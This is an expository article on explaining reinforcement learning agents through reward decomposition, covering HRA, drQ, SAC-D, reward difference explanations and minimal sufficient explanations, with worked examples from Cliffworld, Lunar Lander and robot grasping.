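# Reward decomposition and counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning value estimates

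## Value estimates, policies and the question an explanation answers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, and many agents learn to estimate how much reward is still to come. Reinforcement learning agents have mastered games and controlled complex physical systems, but their decisions are hard to explain. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, ask whether an operator should entrust a nuclear fusion reactor to an agent whose decisions the operator cannot understand.

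An agent's estimates of future reward are an obvious place to look for an explanation of its actions. Reward decomposition splits an estimate by kind of reward to show, for example, how much of it comes from saving fuel and how much from not crashing. Counterfactual explanation looks for a small change to the situation that would have led the agent to act differently. How much either method explains depends on how the agent's estimates relate to its actions, which varies between kinds of agent.

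### Returns, Q-values and a corridor

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing an action, or a probability for each action, in a given state.

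The return from time $t$ is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counted at a discount:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

In *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, Murphy notes that the discount can be read as an assumption that the interaction has probability $1-\gamma$ of ending at the next step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, that probability is 0.1.

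The Q-value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. The state value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return of following $\pi$ from $s$ onwards, so it equals the average of the Q-values in $s$, weighted by the probability that $\pi$ gives each action. The advantage, $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, is how much the expected return rises or falls if the agent takes $a$ once in $s$ instead of choosing its action from $\pi$.

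Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates these with a vertical corridor of three squares between two exits, where the agent can step up or down. Leaving through the bottom exit brings a reward of 1, and every other step, including leaving through the top, brings 0. The best policy is to go down from every square. The table gives the Q-values at a discount of 0.9 for that policy and for an agent that chooses between up and down by tossing a fair coin at every step. Solving three simultaneous equations, one for each square, gives the coin-tossing agent's values.

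| Square | Best policy: up | Best policy: down | Coin toss: up | Coin toss: down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Middle | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Lower | 0.81 | 1 | 0.34 | 1 |

From the middle square, stepping down under the best policy brings the reward on the second step, so its Q-value is 0.90. Stepping up first adds two steps, so its Q-value is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. The state value is 0.90, so the advantage is −0.17 for going up and zero for going down. A Q-value is always the value of an action *under some policy*, because it depends on what the agent does next. Under the coin-tosser's policy, the state value of the same square is only 0.38, and stepping down is worth 0.60.

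The discount factor also matters. If $\gamma = 1$ and the agent acts optimally after its first move, both actions in the middle square have a Q-value of 1, because an agent that goes up can turn round and still reach the goal. The Q-values therefore can't explain why the agent chose one action over the other.

### Three connections between estimates and actions

In Q-learning the estimates choose the action. The agent keeps an estimated Q-value for every state and action, and in each state takes the greedy action, the one with the highest estimate. After each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it corrects the estimate for what it just did:

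$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the bracket is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a new one computed from the reward just received and the best estimate at the next state. Murphy traces a run in the corridor with every estimate starting at zero and $\eta = 1$. The first episode changes only the estimate for stepping down from the lower square, which becomes 1. In the second episode, the middle square's "down" becomes 0.9 because it leads to a square now valued at 1. The middle square's "up" stays at zero until the fourth episode, when it rises to 0.73. The greedy action in that square remains "down" from the end of the second episode, even though its margin over "up" falls from 0.9 to 0.17, because the choice depends only on the ranking of the estimates.

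The estimates still determine the agent's action directly. If the entry for "up" rose above 0.90, the agent would go up. The exception is exploration, since a Q-learning agent usually acts at random with some small probability while it learns, instead of using the estimates. Large problems need a neural network in place of the table. A famous example is the deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games from the screen image. Except when exploring, an agent with a network still takes the action with the highest output.

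Actor-critic methods break this link by learning an actor, which outputs the actions, and a separate critic, which estimates Q-values or state values. According to *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), the critic evaluates the actor's choices, and the actor uses the resulting temporal-difference error to improve its policy. In advantage actor-critic, a standard version, each step runs as follows.

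1. The actor's probabilities for the current state produce an action by random draw.
2. The environment returns a reward and a next state.
3. The algorithm computes the error $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$ from the critic's estimates.
4. It moves the critic's estimate for the old state in the direction of $\delta$.
5. It makes the action just taken more probable if $\delta$ is positive and less probable if it is negative.

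Suppose that the critic already holds the best policy's state values and that the actor happens to go up from the middle square. Then $\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.81 - 0.90$, or −0.17, and "up" becomes a little less likely next time. The critic's values affect the actor's later choices through the third step, but they play no part in the first step, where the actor chooses its action. After training, an engineer could delete the critic without changing the agent's behavior.

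An actor that outputs the action directly avoids the search for the action with the highest Q-value, which is easy with two actions but hard when the action is a steering angle or a set of motor torques. But using a separate actor makes it harder to explain the agent by its critic, for two reasons. First, the critic may lag behind the actor, since both are changing at once. Murphy recommends that the critic learn faster, so that it reflects the current policy more accurately. Second, many critics estimate only state values. Advantage actor-critic learns $V(s)$, whereas DDPG and soft actor-critic learn $Q(s,a)$. A state value does not give a separate value for each action, so on its own it cannot show why one action is better than another.

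A critic can also be added to a finished policy, whether a neural network or a handwritten rule, by estimating the policy's Q-values without changing it. The simplest way is to start from a state, take the action in question, let the policy run, and average the returns over many such runs. Temporal-difference learning estimates the same values more efficiently, with the maximum in the Q-learning formula replaced by the value of the action the policy would take. This is called policy evaluation, and the coin-toss columns of the table are an example of its result. Those values are correct, but the coin-tosser still goes up half the time in the middle square, where they favor "down" by 0.45, compared with 0.17 for the best policy.

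### What one number leaves out

Even where the estimates do choose the action, a Q-value by itself is a poor explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, gives the example of a racing game in which the agent may swerve to get closer to the goal, which increases its reward, or to avoid an obstacle and the penalty for crashing. If swerving has a Q-value of 8 and driving straight on has 5, the lead of 3 might be all progress towards the goal, or it might be 5 points of avoided crash penalty less 2 points for the longer way round. Someone deciding whether the car is safe would want to know which, but the two Q-values are the same in either case.

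Designers often build a reward as a sum of meaningful parts but give the agent only the total. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that the reward function for the video game Dota 2 adds up more than ten types of reward, including net worth, kills, deaths and assists. An agent that learns from the total has no separate value estimate for each part, so nobody can recover those estimates from its Q-values.

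A Q-value also combines all the rewards that may follow an action into one number. In the corridor, the 0.81 for stepping down from the upper square represents a guaranteed reward of 1 that arrives on the third step. A single step with an 81 per cent chance of the same reward would have the same Q-value, and so would one that brought a gain of 10 and a loss of 9.19. The number alone doesn't show the delay, risk or trade-offs between good and bad events behind it, and splitting the estimate by kind of reward recovers only some of this information.

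### Why this rather than that

Someone who asks why a car swerved usually has an alternative in mind, such as braking or carrying straight on. In discussions of explanation, what happened is called the fact and the alternative is called the foil. "To avoid the obstacle" explains why the car didn't carry straight on, but not why it didn't brake, since braking might also have avoided the crash. A good answer cites a difference between the fact and the foil, and can leave out most of what they have in common.

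The foil can be another action or a whole other policy, and the answer changes with it. If the question is why the best policy goes down from the middle square rather than up, the answer is that going up delays the reward by two steps. If the question is why it always goes down rather than tossing a coin, delay is part of the answer, but a worse problem is that half of the coin-tossing policy's episodes from the middle square end at the top exit with no reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare single actions, aiming to explain "why one action is preferred to another" in a particular state.

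Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines a counterfactual explanation as one that determines which part of the input, such as the state, must change for the model's output to change. In the racing game, the explanation might be that the agent would have driven straight on if the obstacle had been a car's length further away. One can test that claim by giving the policy the changed state and checking its output, without looking at a Q-value. Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers, notes that such methods are under-represented in explainable reinforcement learning.

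One more distinction is necessary, because "explaining the agent" can mean several things. Beechey and colleagues separate three:

- Behaviour is how the agent acts, that is, its decision to take a particular action in a given situation.
- Outcomes are the measurable consequences of that behaviour, such as the return that the agent can expect from it.
- Predictions are estimates of those outcomes, which either the agent or an outside observer may make, and possibly from information that the agent does not use when it acts.

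Beechey and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds its way by road signs, each of which shows a direction and a distance. At the first junction the arrow points right and the car turns right. The arrow explains the car's behaviour but doesn't affect the outcome, because the road to the left reaches the destination by a route of the same length. The car ignores the printed distance, but an observer who wants to predict how long the trip will take would look at it first. A feature can therefore be an excellent guide to the prediction and play no part in the decision. According to Beechey and colleagues, earlier work that explained agents with Shapley values (a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors) often failed to distinguish between behaviour, outcome and prediction, which left it unclear what the work was explaining.

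In these terms a Q-value is a prediction, but Saulières classifies reward decomposition as a method for explaining an agent's choice of action, which is behaviour. Both descriptions can be right if the agent chooses actions by their Q-values, as a greedy Q-learning agent does. For an actor-critic agent, or a policy evaluated only after it was finished, it takes further argument to show that an explanation of the Q-value also explains the choice.

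We can explain an agent's estimates and actions in three ways. The first is to split the value estimate into the kinds of reward that make it up. The second is to compare the chosen action with an alternative, or foil, for each kind of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the resulting list a reward difference explanation, and shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation when it grows too long. The third is to change the state until the agent acts differently. We can judge all three by their faithfulness, which is how far an explanation matches what produced the agent's action. Even if a list of reward differences accurately describes the critic's estimates, it may not explain the policy.

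## Learning a separate value for each kind of reward

To find out how much of a Q-value comes from fuel and how much from crashing, an engineer has to change how the agent learns. At each step the environment returns a list of numbers instead of one total, and the agent learns an estimate for each entry. With $m$ reward components the reward becomes a vector, and the ordinary reward is the sum of its entries:

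$$\vec R(s,a) = \big(R_1(s,a), \dots, R_m(s,a)\big), \qquad R(s,a) = \sum_{c=1}^{m} R_c(s,a)$$

The component value $Q_{\pi,c}(s,a)$ is the Q-value that counts only component $c$ of the reward. The component values add up to the Q-value:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_c R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_c \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_c Q_{\pi,c}(s,a)$$

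The derivation requires only that the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, so it holds in random environments and for correlated components. In the racing game, suppose swerving has a Q-value of 8, made up of 9 for progress and −1 for crashes, while driving straight on has a Q-value of 5, made up of 11 for progress and −6 for crashes. A greedy agent would swerve, giving up some progress to avoid a crash.

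Every term in the sum must be computed for the same policy $\pi$. If the progress value is computed for one way of driving from here on and the crash value for another, their sum is generally not the Q-value of either. The main learning methods differ in whether they meet this condition.

### From faster learning to explanation

Researchers first split rewards to build agents rather than to explain them. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built a complex agent out of simpler subagents. Each subagent has its own reward function and learns its own Q-values, and a central arbitrator picks the action with the largest sum of Q-values across subagents. Russell and Zimdars found that the whole agent reaches an optimal policy if the subagents learn with SARSA, which evaluates the actions the agent actually takes, but a suboptimal one if each subagent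 runs Q-learning on its own reward.

In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) used Q-learning for each component, giving up optimality for speed. The value of one piece of fruit in a maze depends almost entirely on where the agent is and whether the fruit is still there, so it is much easier to learn than the value of the whole maze. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, their Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) scored 25,304 points from the standard start, against 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier method.

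That score is weak evidence that the component values are accurate. The winning version rescaled the point-scoring components to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplied the ghost components by −10, because the ghosts otherwise outweighed the last few pellets on the screen and the agent could not finish a level. The resulting values help the agent choose good actions, but they don't estimate how many points it will score.

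In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues used reward decomposition to explain an agent's choices. They worked with programs in which the programmer leaves some choices open for reinforcement learning to fill in, and they let the programmer label each reward with a type. In their example, an agent has 100 steps to collect fruit on a grid where lightning strikes at random, more often in some places than in others. The reward has nine types, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. The total Q-values show only that moving right is better than moving down, but the component values also show that moving right should yield more of almost every fruit with a lower risk of lightning. To learn these values, they used the SARSA method of Russell and Zimdars.

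Juozapaitis and colleagues then asked whether such methods learn the correct component values. An agent can play well with wrong component values, as long as the best action still has the highest sum, but an explanation built from those values would be false.

### Three update rules

All three methods that Juozapaitis and colleagues compare correct a component estimate in the same way after a step from $s$ to $s'$ with component reward $r_c$:

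$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a') - Q_c(s,a)\,]$$

They differ only in the next action $a'$.

| Method | Next action $a'$ in the update | What the component values describe |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | $\arg\max_{a} Q_c(s',a)$, chosen separately for each component | A different policy for each component |
| Decomposed SARSA (drSARSA) | The action the agent actually takes next, exploration included | The exploring policy |
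| Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) | $\arg\max_{a} \sum_c Q_c(s',a)$, the same for all components | The greedy policy |

In a small example, an agent stands between two exits. One gives a reward of 10 in gold, the other gives 15 in treasure, and both end the episode. The agent can also wait, which gives no reward and leaves it where it is. The discount factor is 0.99, and the SARSA agent picks an action at random 10 per cent of the time.

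| Method | Take gold | Take treasure | Wait: gold part | Wait: treasure part | Wait: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 10 | 15 | 9.90 | 14.85 | 24.75 |
| drSARSA | 10 | 15 | 0.34 | 14.33 | 14.67 |
| drQ | 10 | 15 | 0 | 14.85 | 14.85 |

HRA computes the gold value of waiting as $0.99 \times 10$, as if the agent will take the gold next, and the treasure value as $0.99 \times 15$, as if it will take the treasure next. Each value is correct for some policy, but no policy can collect both rewards. Their sum makes waiting look like the best action by far, and since waiting leaves the agent in the same position, it waits forever and earns nothing. drQ computes both values as if the agent will next take the action with the highest total, which is taking the treasure. Waiting is then worth 0 in gold and 14.85 in treasure, less than the 15 from taking the treasure now, so the agent takes it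 at once.

The failure can also occur at discounts well below 1. In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) analyzed the general case of two exits with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$. The agent waits whenever the discount exceeds both $r_1/(r_1+r_2)$ and $r_2/(r_1+r_2)$, so with rewards of 10 and 15, it waits at any discount above 0.6. They call such a state an attractor, and they distinguish it from the old puzzle of the donkey that starves because it can't choose between equally good food and water. A coin toss would save the donkey, but an agent in an attractor strictly prefers doing nothing, and adding randomness to its choices doesn't remove that preference.

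The same thing happened in Pac-Boy, a maze game where the agent collects fruit and avoids two ghosts. With a discount of 0.9, an agent trained by HRA's rule went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It played almost perfectly with a discount of 0.4, but a discount that low gives distant fruit almost no weight. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the low-discount agent did worse than one that used drQ's rule with a discount of 0.9, even when the drQ agent's noise had a hundred times the variance.

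drSARSA takes the treasure too, but its component values are slightly off. The 0.34 of gold under "wait" comes from the chance that the agent will later stumble into the gold exit while exploring. Engineers usually switch exploration off after training, and the agent that remains will never take the gold. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that exploring less doesn't solve the problem, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent doesn't prefer, and the agent learns those by trying them.

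In a variant of HRA whose component values add up exactly, van Seijen and colleagues replaced the maximum with an average over all actions, so every component evaluates an agent that acts at random. In the example, waiting is then worth about 4.9 in gold and 7.4 in treasure. The sum is a true Q-value, but for the random policy rather than the one the agent will follow. An agent that acts greedily on these numbers takes the treasure, but the component values are calculated for a future in which it often takes the gold.

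### Why drQ converges

Adding up drQ's updates over all components gives ordinary Q-learning on the total reward. The component rewards sum to $r$, and since every component uses the action that maximises the sum, the next-state terms add up to $\gamma \max_{a} Q(s',a)$. The standard convergence proofs for Q-learning therefore show that the total estimate approaches the optimal Q-value, but they don't cover the individual components, which could be wrong and still have the right sum.

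Juozapaitis and colleagues prove this for agents that keep their estimates in a table. If $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $Q_c^t$ is the estimate after $t$ updates, then with probability 1

$$Q_c^t(s,a) \to Q_{\pi^*,c}(s,a) \quad \text{for every component } c, \text{ state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

The conditions for convergence are the usual ones for Q-learning. The agent has to update every state-action pair infinitely often, and the learning rates for each pair must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. Roughly, the rates must shrink slowly enough to overcome a bad starting estimate and fast enough for random noise to average out.

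The usual proof relies on a contraction, an update that always brings two different sets of estimates closer together. drQ's component update doesn't appear to be one. If the gold exit and the treasure exit had almost the same total value, a tiny change in the estimates could switch the greedy action from the treasure exit to the gold exit, and the gold part of the value of waiting would jump from zero to nearly the full value of the gold. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the update is not a contraction early in learning but becomes one after a finite number of updates, with the correct component values as its fixed point. This happens because once the total estimates are accurate enough to determine which action is best, the component updates only evaluate a fixed policy.

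Exact ties are an exception to that reasoning. If both exits gave a reward of 15, going to either would be optimal, and the total value of waiting would be 14.85. Whether that value came from gold or treasure would depend on how the agent broke the tie, so the component values of the optimal policy would be undefined without a tie-breaking rule.

Laroche and colleagues had already shown that the same update rule gives the optimal total value if every component receives the full state. But HRA learned quickly because each component received only the part of the state relevant to it. A component with information about only one piece of fruit can't determine which action maximises the sum over all of them, so its update relies on a guess and the guarantee no longer holds. Even so, Laroche and colleagues never saw learning fail to converge in their experiments.

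For problems too large for a table, Juozapaitis and colleagues combine drQ with the deep Q-network and call the result drDQN. Each component has its own network, or its own output on a shared one, with parameters $\theta_c$. The agent stores its experiences, draws a random batch of $k$ of them and reduces the squared error

$$L(\theta_c) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(y_{c,i} - Q_c(s_i,a_i;\theta_c)\big)^2, \qquad y_{c,i} = r_{c,i} + \gamma\, Q_c(s'_i, a_i^+; \theta'_c)$$

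$$a_i^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s'_i,a';\theta'_c)$$

When $s'_i$ ends the episode, the target is $r_{c,i}$. The parameters $\theta'_c$ come from an older copy of the network that the algorithm refreshes periodically, so the targets don't shift with every update. The convergence theorem doesn't extend to this version. According to *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021), the RD² method of Lin and colleagues (2020) also picks the next action using the sum.

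### Checking the values in Cliffworld

In most environments, researchers can't check the learned component values because they don't know the true ones. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore built Cliffworld, a grid small enough to solve exactly. Its cells contain cliffs (−10), gold (+10), a monster that carries a penalty, a poor treasure (+1) and a rich one (+15). Falling off a cliff, meeting the monster or taking a treasure ends the episode. The reward has four components, one each for cliffs, gold, monsters and treasure. The best route runs around and along the cliffs to the rich treasure.

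At regular points in training, the researchers used the known rules of the grid to compute the exact component values of the agent's current greedy policy, then measured the average absolute difference between these values and the agent's estimates. Averaged over five runs, the differences for drDQN and the deep version of drSARSA fell almost to zero, and both agents learned the best route. The differences for HRA stayed large, and it failed to learn that route.

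In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent keeps moving right into the wall until the episode ends. It does this because its treasure component gives similar values to all four actions, while its gold component predicts extra gold for every action except going up, which takes the treasure and ends the episode. After any other move, the gold component counts the reward from going to the gold, while the treasure component still counts the reward from taking the treasure, as in the two-exit example.

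The experiment is strong evidence against HRA as a source of explanations, but its support for drDQN is narrower. Each network was linear and received only the agent's position, with a separate input for each cell, so it was equivalent to a table with one adjustable number for each cell and action. The near-zero error confirms that the update rule works, but it doesn't show that a deep network with overlapping inputs would be as accurate. drSARSA's exploration problem was also too small to matter here, even though the agent kept exploring 10 per cent of the time.

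### Wrong signs in Lunar Lander

Lunar Lander is a standard test in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. The agent gains 100 points for landing safely and loses 100 for crashing. Other reward components penalize fuel use or add shaping rewards, such as for low speed and an upright angle. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained all three methods with a hidden layer of 64 units. drDQN and drSARSA learned to land safely nearly every time. HRA got steadily worse, and its agent crashed by toppling over or flying out of the frame.

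Just before one of these crashes, the HRA agent preferred doing nothing to firing its main engine. According to its component values, doing nothing saved fuel and avoided penalties for speed and tilting. Juozapaitis and colleagues conclude that the agent ends the episode quickly to escape further penalties, and they attribute this to HRA maximising each component separately. Lunar Lander is too large for an exact check like the one in Cliffworld, so their diagnosis relies on HRA's component values, which are known to be unreliable. The diagnosis is consistent with what HRA did in Cliffworld.

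The same values revealed a second error. HRA gave large positive estimates for some components that can only be negative, such as the speed penalty. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to Adam, a popular algorithm for adjusting a network's parameters. Adam adapts its step size during training, and early on this can push an estimate slightly above zero. The next targets include that estimate, so the error can grow. HRA is especially prone to this because each component's target uses that component's highest next estimate, which favors estimates that are too high. The error would be very hard to notice in an ordinary agent, which estimates only the total value, because the total in Lunar Lander can be positive or negative.

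### Component critics in actor-critic agents

drQ and drDQN need to find the action with the highest sum, which is impractical when an action is a set of motor torques. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method to actor-critic agents. They wanted a tool for engineers who have to work out why an agent isn't learning.

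Their recipe has three steps:

1. Give the critic one output for each reward component instead of a single output.
2. Train each output with the algorithm's usual update, using only that component's reward.
3. Add the outputs together, with a weight $w_c$ for each, and train the actor on the sum.

In the second step, every component evaluates the next action the actor would take. All the component values therefore describe the same policy, which prevents the error in HRA. The component values don't include the weights, so an engineer can change the weights during training without changing what each output has to predict.

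MacGlashan and colleagues applied reward decomposition to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that adds a bonus for keeping the actor's choices random. Their version, SAC-D, treats the bonus as one more reward component. Applying the method directly did significantly worse than SAC, so they had to make two changes.

SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, since actor-critic agents tend to overestimate values. Taking the lower estimate for each component separately can make the total too low. Suppose one critic's components are 5 and 1 and the other's are 3 and 2.5. Their totals are 6 and 5.5, but the component-by-component minimums are 3 and 1, which add up to 4. SAC-D instead uses all the components of whichever critic has the lower total, here 3 and 2.5.

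The other change deals with conflicts between the components' gradients in the shared network. A method called CAGrad reweights these gradients at each step so that no component with a large error dominates. This mattered most in a task called Ant, where a simulated four-legged robot rarely falls. The few falls in the training data produced very large errors in the component values, which destabilised learning without CAGrad. When MacGlashan and colleagues removed the rule that ends an episode after a fall, SAC-D without CAGrad did about as well as SAC.

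Across eight simulated control tasks, SAC-D with CAGrad scored slightly higher than SAC on average, but its scores varied more. It did significantly better in the hardest walking task, in which a two-legged robot crosses an obstacle course. But CAGrad slows training. In that task, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D ran 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad ran 26. An engineer can therefore get component values without losing performance, but training may take more than six times as long.

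### How much a component influences the action

A component can have a large value and no effect on what the agent does. If a robot expects 50 points for staying upright whatever it does next, those 50 points can't explain its choice. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore define a component's influence by what would happen without it. Ideally one would train a second agent with the component removed and measure how far its action lies from the original agent's. That would take a full training run for every component, so they compare one small step of improvement with and without the component:

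$$I_c(s) = \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg c}(s,a) \big\rVert = \lambda\,\big\lVert w_c \nabla_a Q_c(s,a) \big\rVert$$

Here $a$ is the actor's action, $Q_{\neg c}$ is the weighted sum without component $c$, and $\lambda$ is the step size. The second equality holds because $Q$ and $Q_{\neg c}$ differ only by $w_c Q_c$. A component's influence is therefore how steeply its value changes with the action. Dividing it by the sum of all influences gives the fractional influence.

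Suppose the action is a throttle setting $a$, and the component values are $4a$ for speed, $-a^2$ for fuel and a constant 50 for staying upright. At $a = 0.5$ the slopes are 4, −1 and 0, so the fractional influences are 80 per cent, 20 per cent and zero.

The shortcut has a weakness when the actor has reached the peak of the total value, because the slopes of the components cancel out there. If there are only two components, their slopes are equal and opposite, so each gets a fractional influence of 50 per cent, even if removing one would change the action a lot and removing the other would hardly change it. The measure identifies the components that are currently pushing the actor to change its action, which aren't always the ones that matter most.

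MacGlashan and colleagues plotted fractional influence along one run of the obstacle course. Forward progress had the most influence for almost the whole run. The penalty for falling had more at two points, first when the robot was close to falling into a pit and then when it was stuck. In the second case, the plot suggests the robot preferred standing still to risking a fall.

They also used the component values to repair agents during training:

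- In Lunar Lander, the value of the landing reward went flat after touchdown, although the true return kept rising. The simulator waits many steps before paying the reward, and the agent's inputs don't change during the wait. Adding an input that counts the steps since the craft stopped moving raised the correlation between predicted and actual returns, over the last 25 steps, from 0.52 to 0.996.
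- The value of the crash penalty drifted above zero once the agent had learned to land. MacGlashan and colleagues capped the training targets at zero and penalised positive estimates. This corrected the sign but didn't improve the agent's landings. Since SAC-D has no separate maximisation, wrong signs are not peculiar to HRA.
- On the obstacle course, the penalty for falling had most of the influence early in training, and the agent learned to stand still. Starting that component's weight at 0.01 and raising it to almost 1 over a million training steps got the robot moving forward sooner.

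Because the weights are kept separate from the component values, one can compute a new total for any set of weights. That total describes how the *current* policy would score under the new weights. An agent retrained with those weights would act differently, and MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the component values don't predict how well it would perform.

### Robots that grasp and land

Much of the work on robots still uses decomposed rewards to speed up learning. HDPG extends HRA to continuous actions and adjusts the weights of the components as it learns. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) takes a similar approach, using a language model to schedule the components.

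In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) use decomposition to explain the actions of a robot arm that picks up objects and a flying robot that looks for a place to land. They argue that explaining individual movements is of little use, because "move left" could be the start of reaching for any of several objects to the left of a gripper. So they define an action as a complete grasp or landing at one point in the camera image. For each reward component, a network produces a value for every pixel, and the robot acts at the pixel where the sum of these values is highest. Training follows drQ's rule, which uses the same next action for all components.

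In the grasping task one component scores an object's colour, because the arm should pick up objects in a fixed order of colours, and the other scores its shape, because it should pick up cubes and leave bowls. Lu and colleagues compare the chosen pixel with the pixel that each component would have chosen by itself:

| Pixel | Object | Colour value | Shape value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Blue cube | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
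| Best for colour | Blue cube | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| Best for shape | Red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

The robot prefers the blue cube to the red one because of its colour, even though the red cube scores higher on shape. Lu and colleagues use templates to turn such comparisons into sentences, or give the numbers to a language model that answers a user's questions about them.

Passing the values to a language model can introduce new errors. Lu and colleagues' example prompt lists the chosen pixel's shape value as 0.09 *lower* than that of the best pixel for colour, but according to the values in the same prompt it is 0.09 higher. A language model that relied on the listed differences would wrongly conclude that the robot had rejected a pixel that was better for both colour and shape.

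## Comparing two actions component by component

To explain why an agent prefers action $a_1$ to a foil $a_2$, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the component values of $a_2$ from those of $a_1$. The resulting list is the reward difference explanation, or RDX, with one entry for each component $c$:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

The entries of an RDX add up to the difference between the two actions' Q-values. In the racing game, the RDX for swerving rather than driving straight is −2 for progress (9 against 11) and +5 for crashes (−1 against −6), so swerving's Q-value is 3 higher.

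Researchers usually draw an RDX as a bar chart. A bar above zero is a reason for $a_1$, a bar below zero is a reason for $a_2$, and its length is the size of the difference in units of reward. A bar can be positive even when both actions have negative values for that component. For example, both crash values are negative, but the crash bar is +5 because the agent expects to lose less by swerving.

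An RDX shows only the differences between two actions, so a component with the same value under both gets no bar, however large that value is. With a chart of the component values themselves, like the one that *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested on 124 people, the reader has to do the subtraction.

### The smallest set of reasons

An RDX with ten or more bars is hard to understand. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which consists of a set of positive reasons and a set of negative ones. The calculation has four steps.

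1. Add up the sizes of all the negative differences. The total, $d$, is the disadvantage of $a_1$.
2. Find the smallest set of positive differences whose sum exceeds $d$. This is the positive set, $\text{MSX}^+$.
3. Add up the positive set without its smallest member. The result, $v$, is the just-insufficient advantage.
4. Find the smallest set of negative differences whose total size exceeds $v$. This is the negative set, $\text{MSX}^-$.

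In symbols:

$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|, \qquad \text{MSX}^+ = \arg\min_M |M| \ \text{ such that } \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

$$v = \sum_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c \; - \min_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c, \qquad \text{MSX}^- = \arg\min_M |M| \ \text{ such that } \sum_{c \in M} -\Delta_c > v$$

Suppose that a racing agent with five reward components brakes instead of overtaking, and that the differences are as follows.

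| Component | Braking minus overtaking | In the MSX? |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | +9 | Yes |
| Penalties for contact | +4 | Yes |
| Fuel | +1 | No |
| Lap time | −10 | Yes |
| Overtaking bonus | −1 | No |

The disadvantage is $d = 10 + 1 = 11$. The crash difference of 9 is less than this, but crashes and contact penalties together total 13, so they form the positive set. They would justify braking even if it had no other advantage. Without the contact penalties, the sum falls to $v = 9$, and the 10 points of lost lap time exceed it. Lap time is therefore the whole negative set, which reduces the explanation from five bars to three and shows why the crash difference alone would not justify braking.

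The three bars add up to 3, the same total as the full RDX, but only because the two omitted bars happen to cancel. In general, the bars in an MSX don't add up to the difference between the Q-values.

A computer can find the positive set without trying every combination by sorting the positive differences and adding them from the largest down until the sum exceeds $d$. This works because no $k$ differences have a larger sum than the $k$ largest. It also satisfies the first tie-breaking rule, which prefers the larger sum among sets of the same size. If some differences are equal, sets can still tie, and Juozapaitis and colleagues then choose by a fixed ordering of the components. They build the negative set in the same way, preferring larger disadvantages.

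An MSX sometimes includes every component. If the differences are +4, +4, +4, −5 and −5, the disadvantage is 10, and exceeding it takes all three positive reasons. Then $v = 8$, and exceeding that takes both negative reasons, so all five bars remain.

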